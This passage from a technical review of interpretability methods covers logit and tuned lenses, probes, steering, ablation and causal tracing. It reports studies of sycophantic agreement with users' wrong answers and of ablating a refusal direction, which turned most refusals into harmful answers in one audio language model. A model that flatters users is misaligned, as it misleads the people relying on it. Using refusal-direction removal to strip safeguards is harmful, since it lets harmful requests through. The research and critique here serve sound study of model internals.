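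A refitted probe's accuracy falls when it can no longer find a direction that separates the labels as well as before, whereas the lens reading falls when the hidden state moves away from the specific direction that leads the model to say the answer next. In the example above, the lens reading falls from $2y$ to zero while the probe's accuracy stays at 100%. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Overthinking the Truth* that high lens accuracy implies that a probe could also do well, but not the reverse.

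Information can still be present in the model when the reading is low. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 reads a passage that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and then starts to repeat it. The model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks low in the lens until the very last layers. The word must have been available somewhere, and the hidden states at the first "plasma" did preserve that token unusually well.

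The logit lens also assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the output layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman et al., 2023) found that this assumption fails for some models. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens, which adds a learned transformation for each layer, produced sensible predictions from earlier layers of the same model.

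Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a newer variant described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the scores of tokens at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top in the middle layers while the model wrote out the numbers. In the last few layers, the predicted next token replaced them.

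### False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues combined the logit lens with ablation in an early experiment on override. They gave 11 models prompts with up to 40 labelled examples of a text classification task, such as sentiment analysis, followed by a new text to classify. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, with every positive review marked "negative", for example.

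In the early layers, the lens was about equally accurate for prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones. The two accuracy curves separated between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J on nearly every dataset. Accuracy then kept rising for prompts with correct examples but fell for those with false ones, so stopping GPT-J at layer 16 gave better answers than running all 28 layers.

Halawi and colleagues removed different components above layer 16 to find out which were responsible. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy over 14 datasets.

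| Removed above layer 16 | After false examples | After correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Feed-forward components | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers altogether. The effect was smaller in GPT-2 XL, where removing late heads gained about four points, and absent in GPT-NeoX.

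Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. They picked the five GPT-J heads that did this most strongly on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Ablating these five, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with false and correct examples on the 14 real datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were correct. Ablating five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. When the lens was applied to the heads' own outputs, the five heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random heads, the average difference was -0.04.

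This is good causal evidence that particular late heads copy the false labels, especially because Halawi and colleagues chose the heads on one dataset and tested them on others. But this copying accounts for only part of the failure. With every layer above 16 removed, false examples still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by about 16 points, more than half of the full model's 28-point gap. The difference in label scores also doesn't show whether the heads lower the correct label's score or only raise the false label's. The second would be an override by a competing signal.

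Eight of the 11 models had received only pre-training, so this kind of late reversal does not require alignment training. Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct, which suggests that the last layers sometimes reduce accuracy on these tasks for reasons other than false examples.

### Agreement with a user's wrong opinion

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users, looks like a similar case. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The seven include Pythia 6.9B, a base model, so some of this agreement arises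 without alignment training.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the lens showed no strong preference for either answer over the first ten layers, with or without the user's opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulled ahead in runs without the opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead in runs with it. Wang, Li and colleagues observe that the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer when the opinion was present, so it did not settle on that answer and then drop it, despite what the paper's title suggests. The first condition for suppression is therefore not met, at least as measured by the lens, although a refitted probe might still find the correct answer in the hidden states.

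Wang, Li and colleagues also patched activations. Copying a hidden state from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the opposite swap raised it to 47%. They take this as proof that late-layer representations cause the behaviour. But they patched layer 32, the last layer before the output layer, where a patch would change the answer no matter where the opinion had taken effect. Patching each layer in turn would be more informative, because the first layer at which the patch works shows the depth by which the opinion's influence has reached the answer position.

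A low reading in the same study may not mean that the information is absent. Whether users presented themselves as beginners or experts changed each model's sycophancy by at most 4.4 points. The hidden states for different levels of expertise also overlapped when plotted along their main directions of variation, and Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models do not encode expertise. But the prompts use different words for each level, so a refitted probe could probably tell the levels apart. The models may represent the user's expertise without using it.

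### Stereotypes and explicit evidence

Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) come closest to meeting all three conditions in *The Wrong Kind of Right*. They wrote 2,032 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the text gives explicit evidence against a person and the right answer is always "yes". In one pair, parents distrust a possible babysitter who has been a bad influence on their children, and the question is whether this person is untrustworthy with kids. The person is a transgender woman in one version and a man in the other.

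All 25 models tested sometimes answered correctly about the man, or his equivalent in other pairs, but wrongly about the member of the stereotyped group. They failed this way in 4.7% to 18.9% of the pairs in which the first answer was correct. Adding a sentence that began "It is not okay to assume" raised the failure rate further, by 35.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B.

For each of three Instruct models, Deng, Feng and colleagues drew 30 failed pairs and 30 control pairs from this second experiment. They used the lens to count how often a middle layer favoured "yes" before the last layer produced "no". They then ranked attention heads by how specific they were to the difference between the two versions of a question, and ablated the highest-ranked ones.

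| Model | Failures that switched from "yes" to "no" | Failures corrected by ablating one head | Failures corrected by ablating ten heads | Controls still correct without ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 33% | 83% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 57% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 7% | 17% | 87% |

For Llama and Mistral, the results fit suppression well. In many failed runs, the right answer appears in the lens output at the middle layers, and ablating a few heads restores it in most. Gemma shows why lens results need to be checked by intervention. Its lens curves had the clearest late reversal of the three models, but ablating ten heads corrected only 17% of its failures. The responsible components may be spread across more heads in this larger model, or lie outside the attention heads.

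The controls are weak evidence that the removed heads are specific to stereotypes. The right answer is always "yes", so removing heads that generally push the model towards "no" would also correct the failures and leave the controls correct. Questions whose evidence supports "no" would test this. Deng, Feng and colleagues also report that none of the control runs switched from "yes" to "no", but this follows from their choosing only controls that end in "yes".

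The researchers also tested the base models to see whether alignment training was responsible. The failure rate rose from 1.3% in base Llama to 6.2% in the Instruct version, and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma. It fell in Mistral, but the base version answered "no" to 78.4% of the questions about the other person, so its failure rate means little. In the late layers, the difference between the two versions of a question was much larger in the Instruct models than in the base models. This comparison is biased towards that result because the researchers had selected pairs on which the Instruct models failed. The base models also received a different prompt format. The rise in Llama's failure rate is better evidence that training contributed, because it was measured over all the pairs.

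### Wrong in the middle layers and right at the end

Late layers can also correct a middle-layer error. Jiaqi Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied this in 17 models with 278 pairs of short contexts. The two contexts in a pair differ in one detail, such as a negation, that reverses which of two tokens is the correct answer. At each layer, Jiaqi Deng used the lens to compute how far the first token's score exceeded the second's in each context, then subtracted one margin from the other:

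$$D_l = m_l(\text{context 1}) - m_l(\text{context 2})$$

The first token is correct in context 1 and the second in context 2, so $D_l$ should be positive. Any general preference for one of the tokens cancels out. A negative value means the lens scores the wrong token higher in at least one of the contexts. At the last layer, the models got at least 97% of the pairs right, but in the middle layers $D_l$ was often negative. Jiaqi Deng calls the largest such drop below zero the wrong-dip.

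The lens exaggerated this effect in some models. As a causal check, Jiaqi Deng transplanted middle-layer hidden states into a neutral prompt and measured which token the model then favoured. For Llama-3-8B, the dip was 0.72 with the lens and 0.023 with the transplant. The comparison between base and Instruct models therefore uses the transplant.

| Model | Change in dip from base to Instruct | Paired t-statistic |
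|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | -0.028 | -2.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | -0.031 | -1.29 |

Alignment training clearly deepened the dip in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion weights or more. The reversal in Llama-3-8B is much less certain, because its t-statistic of -2.31 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, which is weak evidence for one of nine comparisons. Even so, the results rule out a uniform effect of alignment training. Output accuracy hardly differed, so it did not reveal these effects.

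Jiaqi Deng then weakened the contributions of the last 15% of layers to test whether they do the correcting. Removing these contributions entirely lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B only from 98% to 95%, but the new errors fell mostly on pairs with large dips. Among the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11.0% of answers changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On sentences that require keeping track of who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. The last layers therefore correct some answers, but the model still gets most pairs with large dips right without them, so much of the correction must happen earlier.

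Fine-tuning can also change the middle layers while the output stays correct. Training Qwen2.5 1.5B only on correct answers brought its accuracy on new examples to 100% but increased the causal dip from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty for wrong preferences in the middle layers produced the same accuracy with a dip of 0.043.

The reversals that Halawi and colleagues found look much like these on a plot of lens scores. In both, the middle and final layers favour different answers, and telling which layers are right requires knowing the correct answer. A late layer that counteracts an earlier signal may be correcting an error, so the reversal alone does not show that training has taught the model to hide something.

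### Signals that fade before the last layer

Sometimes a signal fades without reversing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic asked nine Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second condition, it told them not to think about the word. Anthropic had already derived a vector for each word from the model's activations, and it measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the hidden states as the model wrote the sentence.

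Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to think about it, most models represented it above the baseline for unrelated words. The gap between the two conditions usually appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above baseline at the last layer, which the study likens to a "motor impulse" to say the word. In Claude Opus 4.1 it had returned to baseline by then, and the study calls it "silent".

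The fade in Opus 4.1 could be suppression, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a simpler cause. More capable models may be so confident about the next token that its representation drowns out everything else. The measurement itself makes this plausible, because the cosine depends on the length of the whole hidden state:

$$\cos(c, h) = \frac{c \cdot h}{\lVert c \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}$$

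Suppose the hidden state has a component of 3 along the word's vector and a total length of 10, so its cosine with that vector is 0.30. If later layers add unrelated material until the length is 30, the cosine falls to 0.10 through dilution, as in the earlier example with two class means, while the component along the word's vector stays at 3. If a late model component instead removed 2 of those 3 units, the cosine would be almost the same.

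A signal can also affect the output even if it fades at its own position before the last layer. Attention at later tokens reads the middle-layer hidden states of earlier tokens, so the signal can still influence the text several words later.

A July 2026 replication tested 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion weights. All represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. The signal's fade by the last layer was clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models and absent from the Tulu 3 models, which build on Llama 3.1. Even when the signal stayed strong at the last layer, the Qwen and Gemma models copied the sentence reliably, so a representation that reaches the last layer isn't necessarily an impulse to say the word.

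The replication also tested whether the model's confidence in its next token suppresses a word's signal. If it does, the signal should fade earlier for words where the model settles on its next token earlier. This relationship was weak, reaching statistical significance in only two models with confidence measured by the probability of the correct token, and in none with confidence measured by entropy. However, confidence formed at nearly the same depth for every word, so the test had little variation to work with.

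Both experiments recorded hidden states without disabling any late component, so they cannot establish suppression. Tracking the word's projection onto a fixed vector, instead of the cosine, would show whether the signal shrinks or only becomes a smaller part of the hidden state. If it shrinks, ablating the late components one at a time would show which of them, if any, reduces it.

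## Whether the best-probed layer is where a behaviour is produced

Interventions can also test the most common use of an accuracy profile, which is to give a behaviour an address. If probes for refusal are most accurate at layer 18, a researcher may say that refusal "sits" there and pick that layer for monitoring or editing. This runs together four places in the network that can all be different:

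- where the model first computes the feature
- where a probe reads the feature most accurately
- where adding the feature changes the output
- where removing the feature changes the output

The profile directly shows only where a probe reads the feature best. To find out where the feature affects the output, researchers intervene on the hidden state $h$ in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction $v$, a vector of length 1, and tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Directional ablation subtracts whatever component $h$ has along $v$, and tests whether the feature is necessary for the behaviour:

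$$\text{steering: } h \to h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h \to h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

### A model in which all four differ

Suppose a ten-layer model decides at the last token of a prompt whether to refuse. Layers 2, 4, 6 and 8 each use the earlier tokens to classify the request and write the result to a separate coordinate, +1 for harmful and -1 for harmless. Layer 2 uses only a few keywords and is right for 80% of requests, while the other three are always right. No later layer uses the result from layer 2 or layer 4. Layer 9 starts a refusal if the result from layer 6 or layer 8 is +1.

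A researcher intervenes after one layer at a time, setting every verdict written so far either to +1 in a harmless request or to 0 in a harmful one.

| Layer | Refitted probe | Harmless request, verdicts set to +1 | Harmful request, verdicts set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | Model answers | Model refuses |
| 4 | 100% | Model answers | Model refuses |
| 6 | 100% | Model refuses | Model refuses |
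| 8 | 100% | Model refuses | Model answers |

The model first computes harmfulness at layer 2, and probe accuracy peaks at layer 4. Adding the harmfulness signal has no effect on refusal until layer 6. Erasing it has no effect until layer 8, because the model recomputes the signal there after an erasure at layer 6. The signal at layer 4 therefore plays no part in refusal, even though the probe is most accurate there.

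### Information that a task does not need

Real networks also hold decodable information that they do not use. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the labels a probe has to learn, whereas Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed what the network had to learn. Their networks, most of them recurrent, read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers.

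The researchers then probed the trained networks for tense, using a separate set of sentences in both tenses. In a network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance accuracy was 50%. Probes for subject number and object number gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training data. In another experiment, the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller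 networks.

These networks are much smaller and older than current language models, but the explanation also applies to them. Training rewards a network for solving its task and often does nothing to remove information the task doesn't need.

### Amnesic probing

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove it from the hidden states and measure how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*, using a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. They fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed the directions it used from the hidden states. They repeated this with new probes until a probe's accuracy was at most one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and measured how often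 it still predicted the right word.

The table shows their results at the last layer, where BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before they removed any directions. The last column shows the results of removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
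| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt word prediction. The rank correlation was close to zero, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate one. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, because probes found them with 83 to 85% accuracy, yet deleting them very slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the information probes find in the last layer is left over.

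The main weakness of the method is that it can remove other information along with the target property. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions to delete grammatical relations leaves only 30. Removing as many random directions was nearly as harmful, so the fall to 7.1% is weak evidence about the role of grammar. As a second control, the researchers gave the true labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for most properties but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed other information as well.

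Removing even one direction can damage other features. Suppose that a second feature has a direction $f$ of length 1, and that its cosine with $v$ is 0.6. Ablating $v$ changes the signal that a later component reads along $f$ from 1 to

$$f \cdot \big(f - (v \cdot f)\,v\big) = 1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

The second feature has lost over a third of its strength, and any change in the output could come from that loss.

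The method can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear probe can detect, and a model could still use a non-linear encoding of the property. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered to within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

When BERT had to guess a masked word, probes could decode part of speech accurately only towards the last of its 12 layers, but deleting that information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. When the word was visible, the probes were over 80% accurate at every layer, and deletion did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell by about 41 points. Probe accuracy alone would not have shown that layer 3 mattered in the first case or that layer 11 mattered most in the second.

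### When other components compensate

Suppose one component normally adds 5 to a model's margin in favour of refusing. A later component normally adds nothing, but adds 4 if the first component's contribution is missing.

| Intervention | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Add another 5 at the first component | +5 |
| Ablate the first component | -1 |
| Ablate the later component | 0 |
| Ablate both | -5 |

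The first component looks important under steering but nearly irrelevant under ablation. The later component looks irrelevant on its own, although it keeps the refusal in place. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Because of it, a single ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. *Refit the Probe* makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

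*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) found a clear mismatch between how well a direction can be read from a model and the effect of removing it. The paper studied models that attach a speech front end to an already safety-trained text model. It measured the refusal margin, which compares the scores of opening tokens such as "Sorry" with those of tokens such as "Sure". In the main model, a single direction separated harmful from harmless spoken requests almost perfectly at every language-model layer tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.997.

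Before ablation, the margin on harmful requests averaged 6.85. Removing the direction at an early layer lowered it by only 0.10, but removing it just past the middle of the network lowered it by 7.10. The probe accuracy profile was flat, so it did not show this difference.

Removing the direction from eight consecutive layers, starting at the early one, lowered the margin by 6.01. Self-repair could explain this result, since later layers may restore the signal when the direction is removed from only one early layer. But removing it from just the last of the eight layers also has a large effect, so Foo and Lee do not treat the result as proof of self-repair. They also stress that their ablations show where the margin depends on the direction, which may not be where the model computes refusal.

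Two further results limit what the margin can show. Only the harmless requests came from templates, so the direction partly reflected phrasing. With naturally worded harmless requests, the mid-network effect shrank to 1.79, still far larger than the early-network effect (0.03). A lower margin also did not always change the reply. Ablation turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in the main model but none in another model, whose margin fell by a similar amount.

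### Adding and removing one direction in Llama 3.3 70B

*From Behavior to Mechanism* combines a profile with both interventions. Ali Jalal-Kamali gave 100 requests with a slightly unsuitable premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, to Llama 3.3 70B. For 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Probes at the last prompt token predicted which requests led to a question. Their accuracy levelled off from layer 36 to layer 76, and the ambiguity of the requests explained only part of their success.

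To test whether the signal affected the replies, Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute a direction at layer 40. The direction was the average hidden state before a clarifying question minus the average before any other reply. For the other half, Jalal-Kamali added a multiple $\alpha$ of this direction to the hidden state at layer 40 for every token during generation, and a panel of language models classified the replies.

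| Strength $\alpha$ | -12 | -6 | -3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The median hidden state at this layer has a length of 12.1, so the strongest pushes are about as long as the hidden state and could have unusual effects. The smaller pushes are better evidence, and at a quarter of that length they already lowered the rate to 16% in one direction and raised it to 50% in the other. The replies stayed fluent even with the strongest pushes.

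For the ablation, Jalal-Kamali removed the layer-40 direction at all 80 layers so that no later layer could write it back. Jalal-Kamali then repeated the experiment with the two halves swapped.

| Test requests | No ablation | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| First half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The random direction is an important control, because removing it changed the wording of most replies but hardly affected the number of clarifying questions. The directions from the two halves were similar, with a cosine of 0.82. These results are good evidence that the model's choice depends on this direction, though the model still asked some clarifying questions after it was removed.

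The steering and ablation experiments do not show where the model makes the choice, because the steering used only layer 40 and the ablation covered every layer at once. The probe curve does not show this either, since accuracy varied by only about four points over the 40 layers of its plateau. Finding the location would require repeating the interventions on one layer or group of layers at a time, as Foo and Lee did.

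It is also unclear whether the direction encodes a decision to ask a clarifying question or the ambiguity of the request, which then leads the model to ask one. Steering or ablating the direction would change the number of clarifying questions in either case.

### Harmfulness and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same ambiguity with harmful requests. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two kinds could be detecting either the harm in the request or the coming refusal. The researchers therefore examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

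The result depended on the token position. At the last token of the user's instruction, the exceptions' hidden states were closer to those of other requests with the same harmfulness. At the last of the fixed markers that follow the instruction, they were closer to those of requests that had received the same response. Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

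Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so counting refusals would not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction mainly makes it produce refusal wording.

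A peak in a harmful-versus-harmless profile could thus mark the recognition of harm, with the refusal forming elsewhere.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Even a causal method of localisation can be a poor guide to which layer of a model to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for facts such as the city where a landmark stands. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the tokens naming the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

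Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then used ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward component, to make the model give false answers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing there should work best.

A stronger tracing effect did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of -0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

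Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible change at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer, and tracing had little left to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing and strengthening facts. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

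Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions, so the tracing results aren't wrong just because they fail to predict edits.

Later work mostly supports the distinction, but the size of the mismatch varies. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Across layers, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in one of these models, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream, because edits to Dream still worked well at layers where the tracing effect had faded.

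The layer to which a fact is traced can also change with the wording of the prompt. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence the model had to complete.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to select the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose outputs best predicted whether an answer was truthful. They then applied a standard edit, which adds the average difference between a head's outputs for truthful and untruthful answers. Editing the selected heads improved the model's truthfulness much more than editing 16 random ones. On that evidence, truthfulness seemed to be located in the selected heads.

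The selected heads lost their advantage when Wang and Veitch used a better edit, which they trained directly to favour truthful answers and restricted to the chosen heads. Edits at random heads were then often as effective as edits at the selected ones, and about as effective as training all the heads. When Wang and Veitch tested 24 heads one at a time, five each matched the effect of training all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

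A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control a behaviour, but many other locations may be able to control it too. The first comparison favoured the probe-selected heads because the probes and the standard edit relied on the same differences between activations. Steering along a probe's direction at its best layer has a similar bias. To show that the peak layer is special, a researcher would have to compare edits at that layer with the best edits available at other layers.

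### Typing errors and the layers they affect

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared three ways of finding the layer responsible for a failure. They introduced errors such as typos and misread characters into maths problems that models could otherwise solve. For each layer, they measured:

- sensitivity, or how far the errors moved the hidden states, calculated as one minus the cosine between the clean and noisy versions
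- causality, or how many failures they could correct by patching in the clean hidden state
- repair, or how much accuracy improved after they trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, in a group of neighbouring layers

Only two of the five main models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3 8B, responded to patching reliably enough for a firm comparison. In both, sensitivity and causality were negatively correlated across layers, with coefficients between -0.72 and -0.88. This makes sense in Llama-3 8B, where the disturbance grew with depth. The largest differences appeared in late layers as a consequence of disturbance in earlier ones, and patching worked best near the start, before the disturbance had spread.

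The Phi-3.5 result is harder to interpret, because Labiosa and colleagues describe its disturbance as large in the early layers, which is also where patching worked best. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation has the statistical weight of only three to five independent observations. Sensitivity measures how far hidden states move, whereas probe accuracy measures whether a label can be decoded from them. The study is therefore more relevant to the general search for a responsible layer than to accuracy profiles.

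The adapters did not work best where patching did. The table gives the change in accuracy on noisy problems, in percentage points, for the three models with usable adapter results.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Worst group of layers | Deepest group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | -1.4 | -0.9 | -5.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | -0.6 | -4.0 | -7.8 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | -2.5 | -6.4 | -6.4 | +1.1 |

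Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers picked out by these diagnostics are the worst places for an adapter. Their conclusion fits Llama-3 8B better than Phi-3.5. Patching worked best at about layers 1 to 8 in both models, but in Phi-3.5 an adapter there lowered performance by only about a point, and the worst group of layers for an adapter was deeper. The safer conclusion is that patching did not identify a good place for an adapter in either model.

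They attribute the mismatch to a difference between the two interventions. Patching supplies the exact clean hidden state for one failed problem. An adapter must learn a general correction and applies it to every input, including clean ones, so every later layer receives altered hidden states. Consistent with this explanation, adapters in earlier layers disrupted the processing of clean problems more. The harm was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the model writes a short answer and errors have less chance to build up.

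## What probes find before and after alignment training

An accuracy profile from an aligned model cannot show what training changed, because the base model may already have had the same peak or late drop. If probes reach 0.91 in the middle of an aligned model, probes on the base model might have reached 0.91 too, or they might have stayed at 0.70 throughout, in which case training made the label easier to read. Similarly, the late dip in the harm curve from the misaligned Qwen models could have existed before the harmful fine-tuning.

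### What a comparison needs

A before-and-after comparison needs a copy of the model from before the training being studied. The texts, labels, prompt format, token position and type of probe must be the same for both models. If each model writes its own replies, a difference in probe accuracy may come from differences in the replies. Researchers can avoid this by running the same replies through both models.

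A before-and-after comparison also needs a control model, because any further training changes the hidden states. The control receives the same amount of training on material unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose a probe's AUROC at some layer is 0.90 before training, 0.84 after alignment training and 0.85 after unrelated training. Alignment training seems to have lowered the AUROC by 0.06, but unrelated training lowered it by 0.05, so only 0.01 of the drop is specific to alignment. In Reblitz-Richardson's fine-tuning experiment, the model trained on Darwin was the control.

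Refitted and transferred probes answer different questions about the new model. A refitted probe shows whether the label is still decodable along any direction, and a probe transferred from the old model shows whether the old direction still works. As with transfer between layers, AUROC is the safer measure. If training adds the same vector $c$ to every hidden state, each score $s$ becomes

$$w \cdot (h + c) + b = s + w \cdot c$$

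If a probe gives positive examples a score of $+2$ and negative ones $-2$, adding $w \cdot c = 3$ changes the scores to 5 and 1. Both are now positive, so accuracy falls to 50%, but positive examples still score higher, so AUROC stays at 1.

The two kinds of probe can give seven combinations of results worth distinguishing. Each entry in the table compares a probe's AUROC on the new model with the original probe's AUROC on the old model.

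| Refitted probe | Transferred probe | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The label is still decodable along the old direction |
| Same | Lower | The label is still decodable, but the old direction no longer serves |
| Lower | Lower | A linear probe finds the label harder to read, through loss, dilution or a change of form |
| Higher | Same | Training added a new signal and left the old one alone |
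| Higher | Higher | Training separated the labels more widely along the old direction |
| Higher | Lower | A new and clearer encoding has taken over from the old one |
| Lower | Same | The refitted probe has probably overfitted, since it could have used the old direction |

These meanings hold only if the control model does not show the same pattern.

### Truthfulness and factual knowledge

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of probe in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* to study the truth of simple statements, such as that New York is in the United States. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with its Instruct version and with a version that had received only supervised fine-tuning. At one layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones and used the result as the probe's weights. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a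 sixth.

| Test topic | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

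On the Instruct model, the base model's probe was at most 2.3 points less accurate than the Instruct model's own probe, and it was more accurate on three topics. The direction it had learned therefore still distinguished true from false statements after training. Some hidden states did change, though, since the same base probe scored 81.1% on cities in the base model and 95.9% in the Instruct model. Training either moved true and false statements about cities further apart or shifted them to a better position relative to the probe's cut-off.

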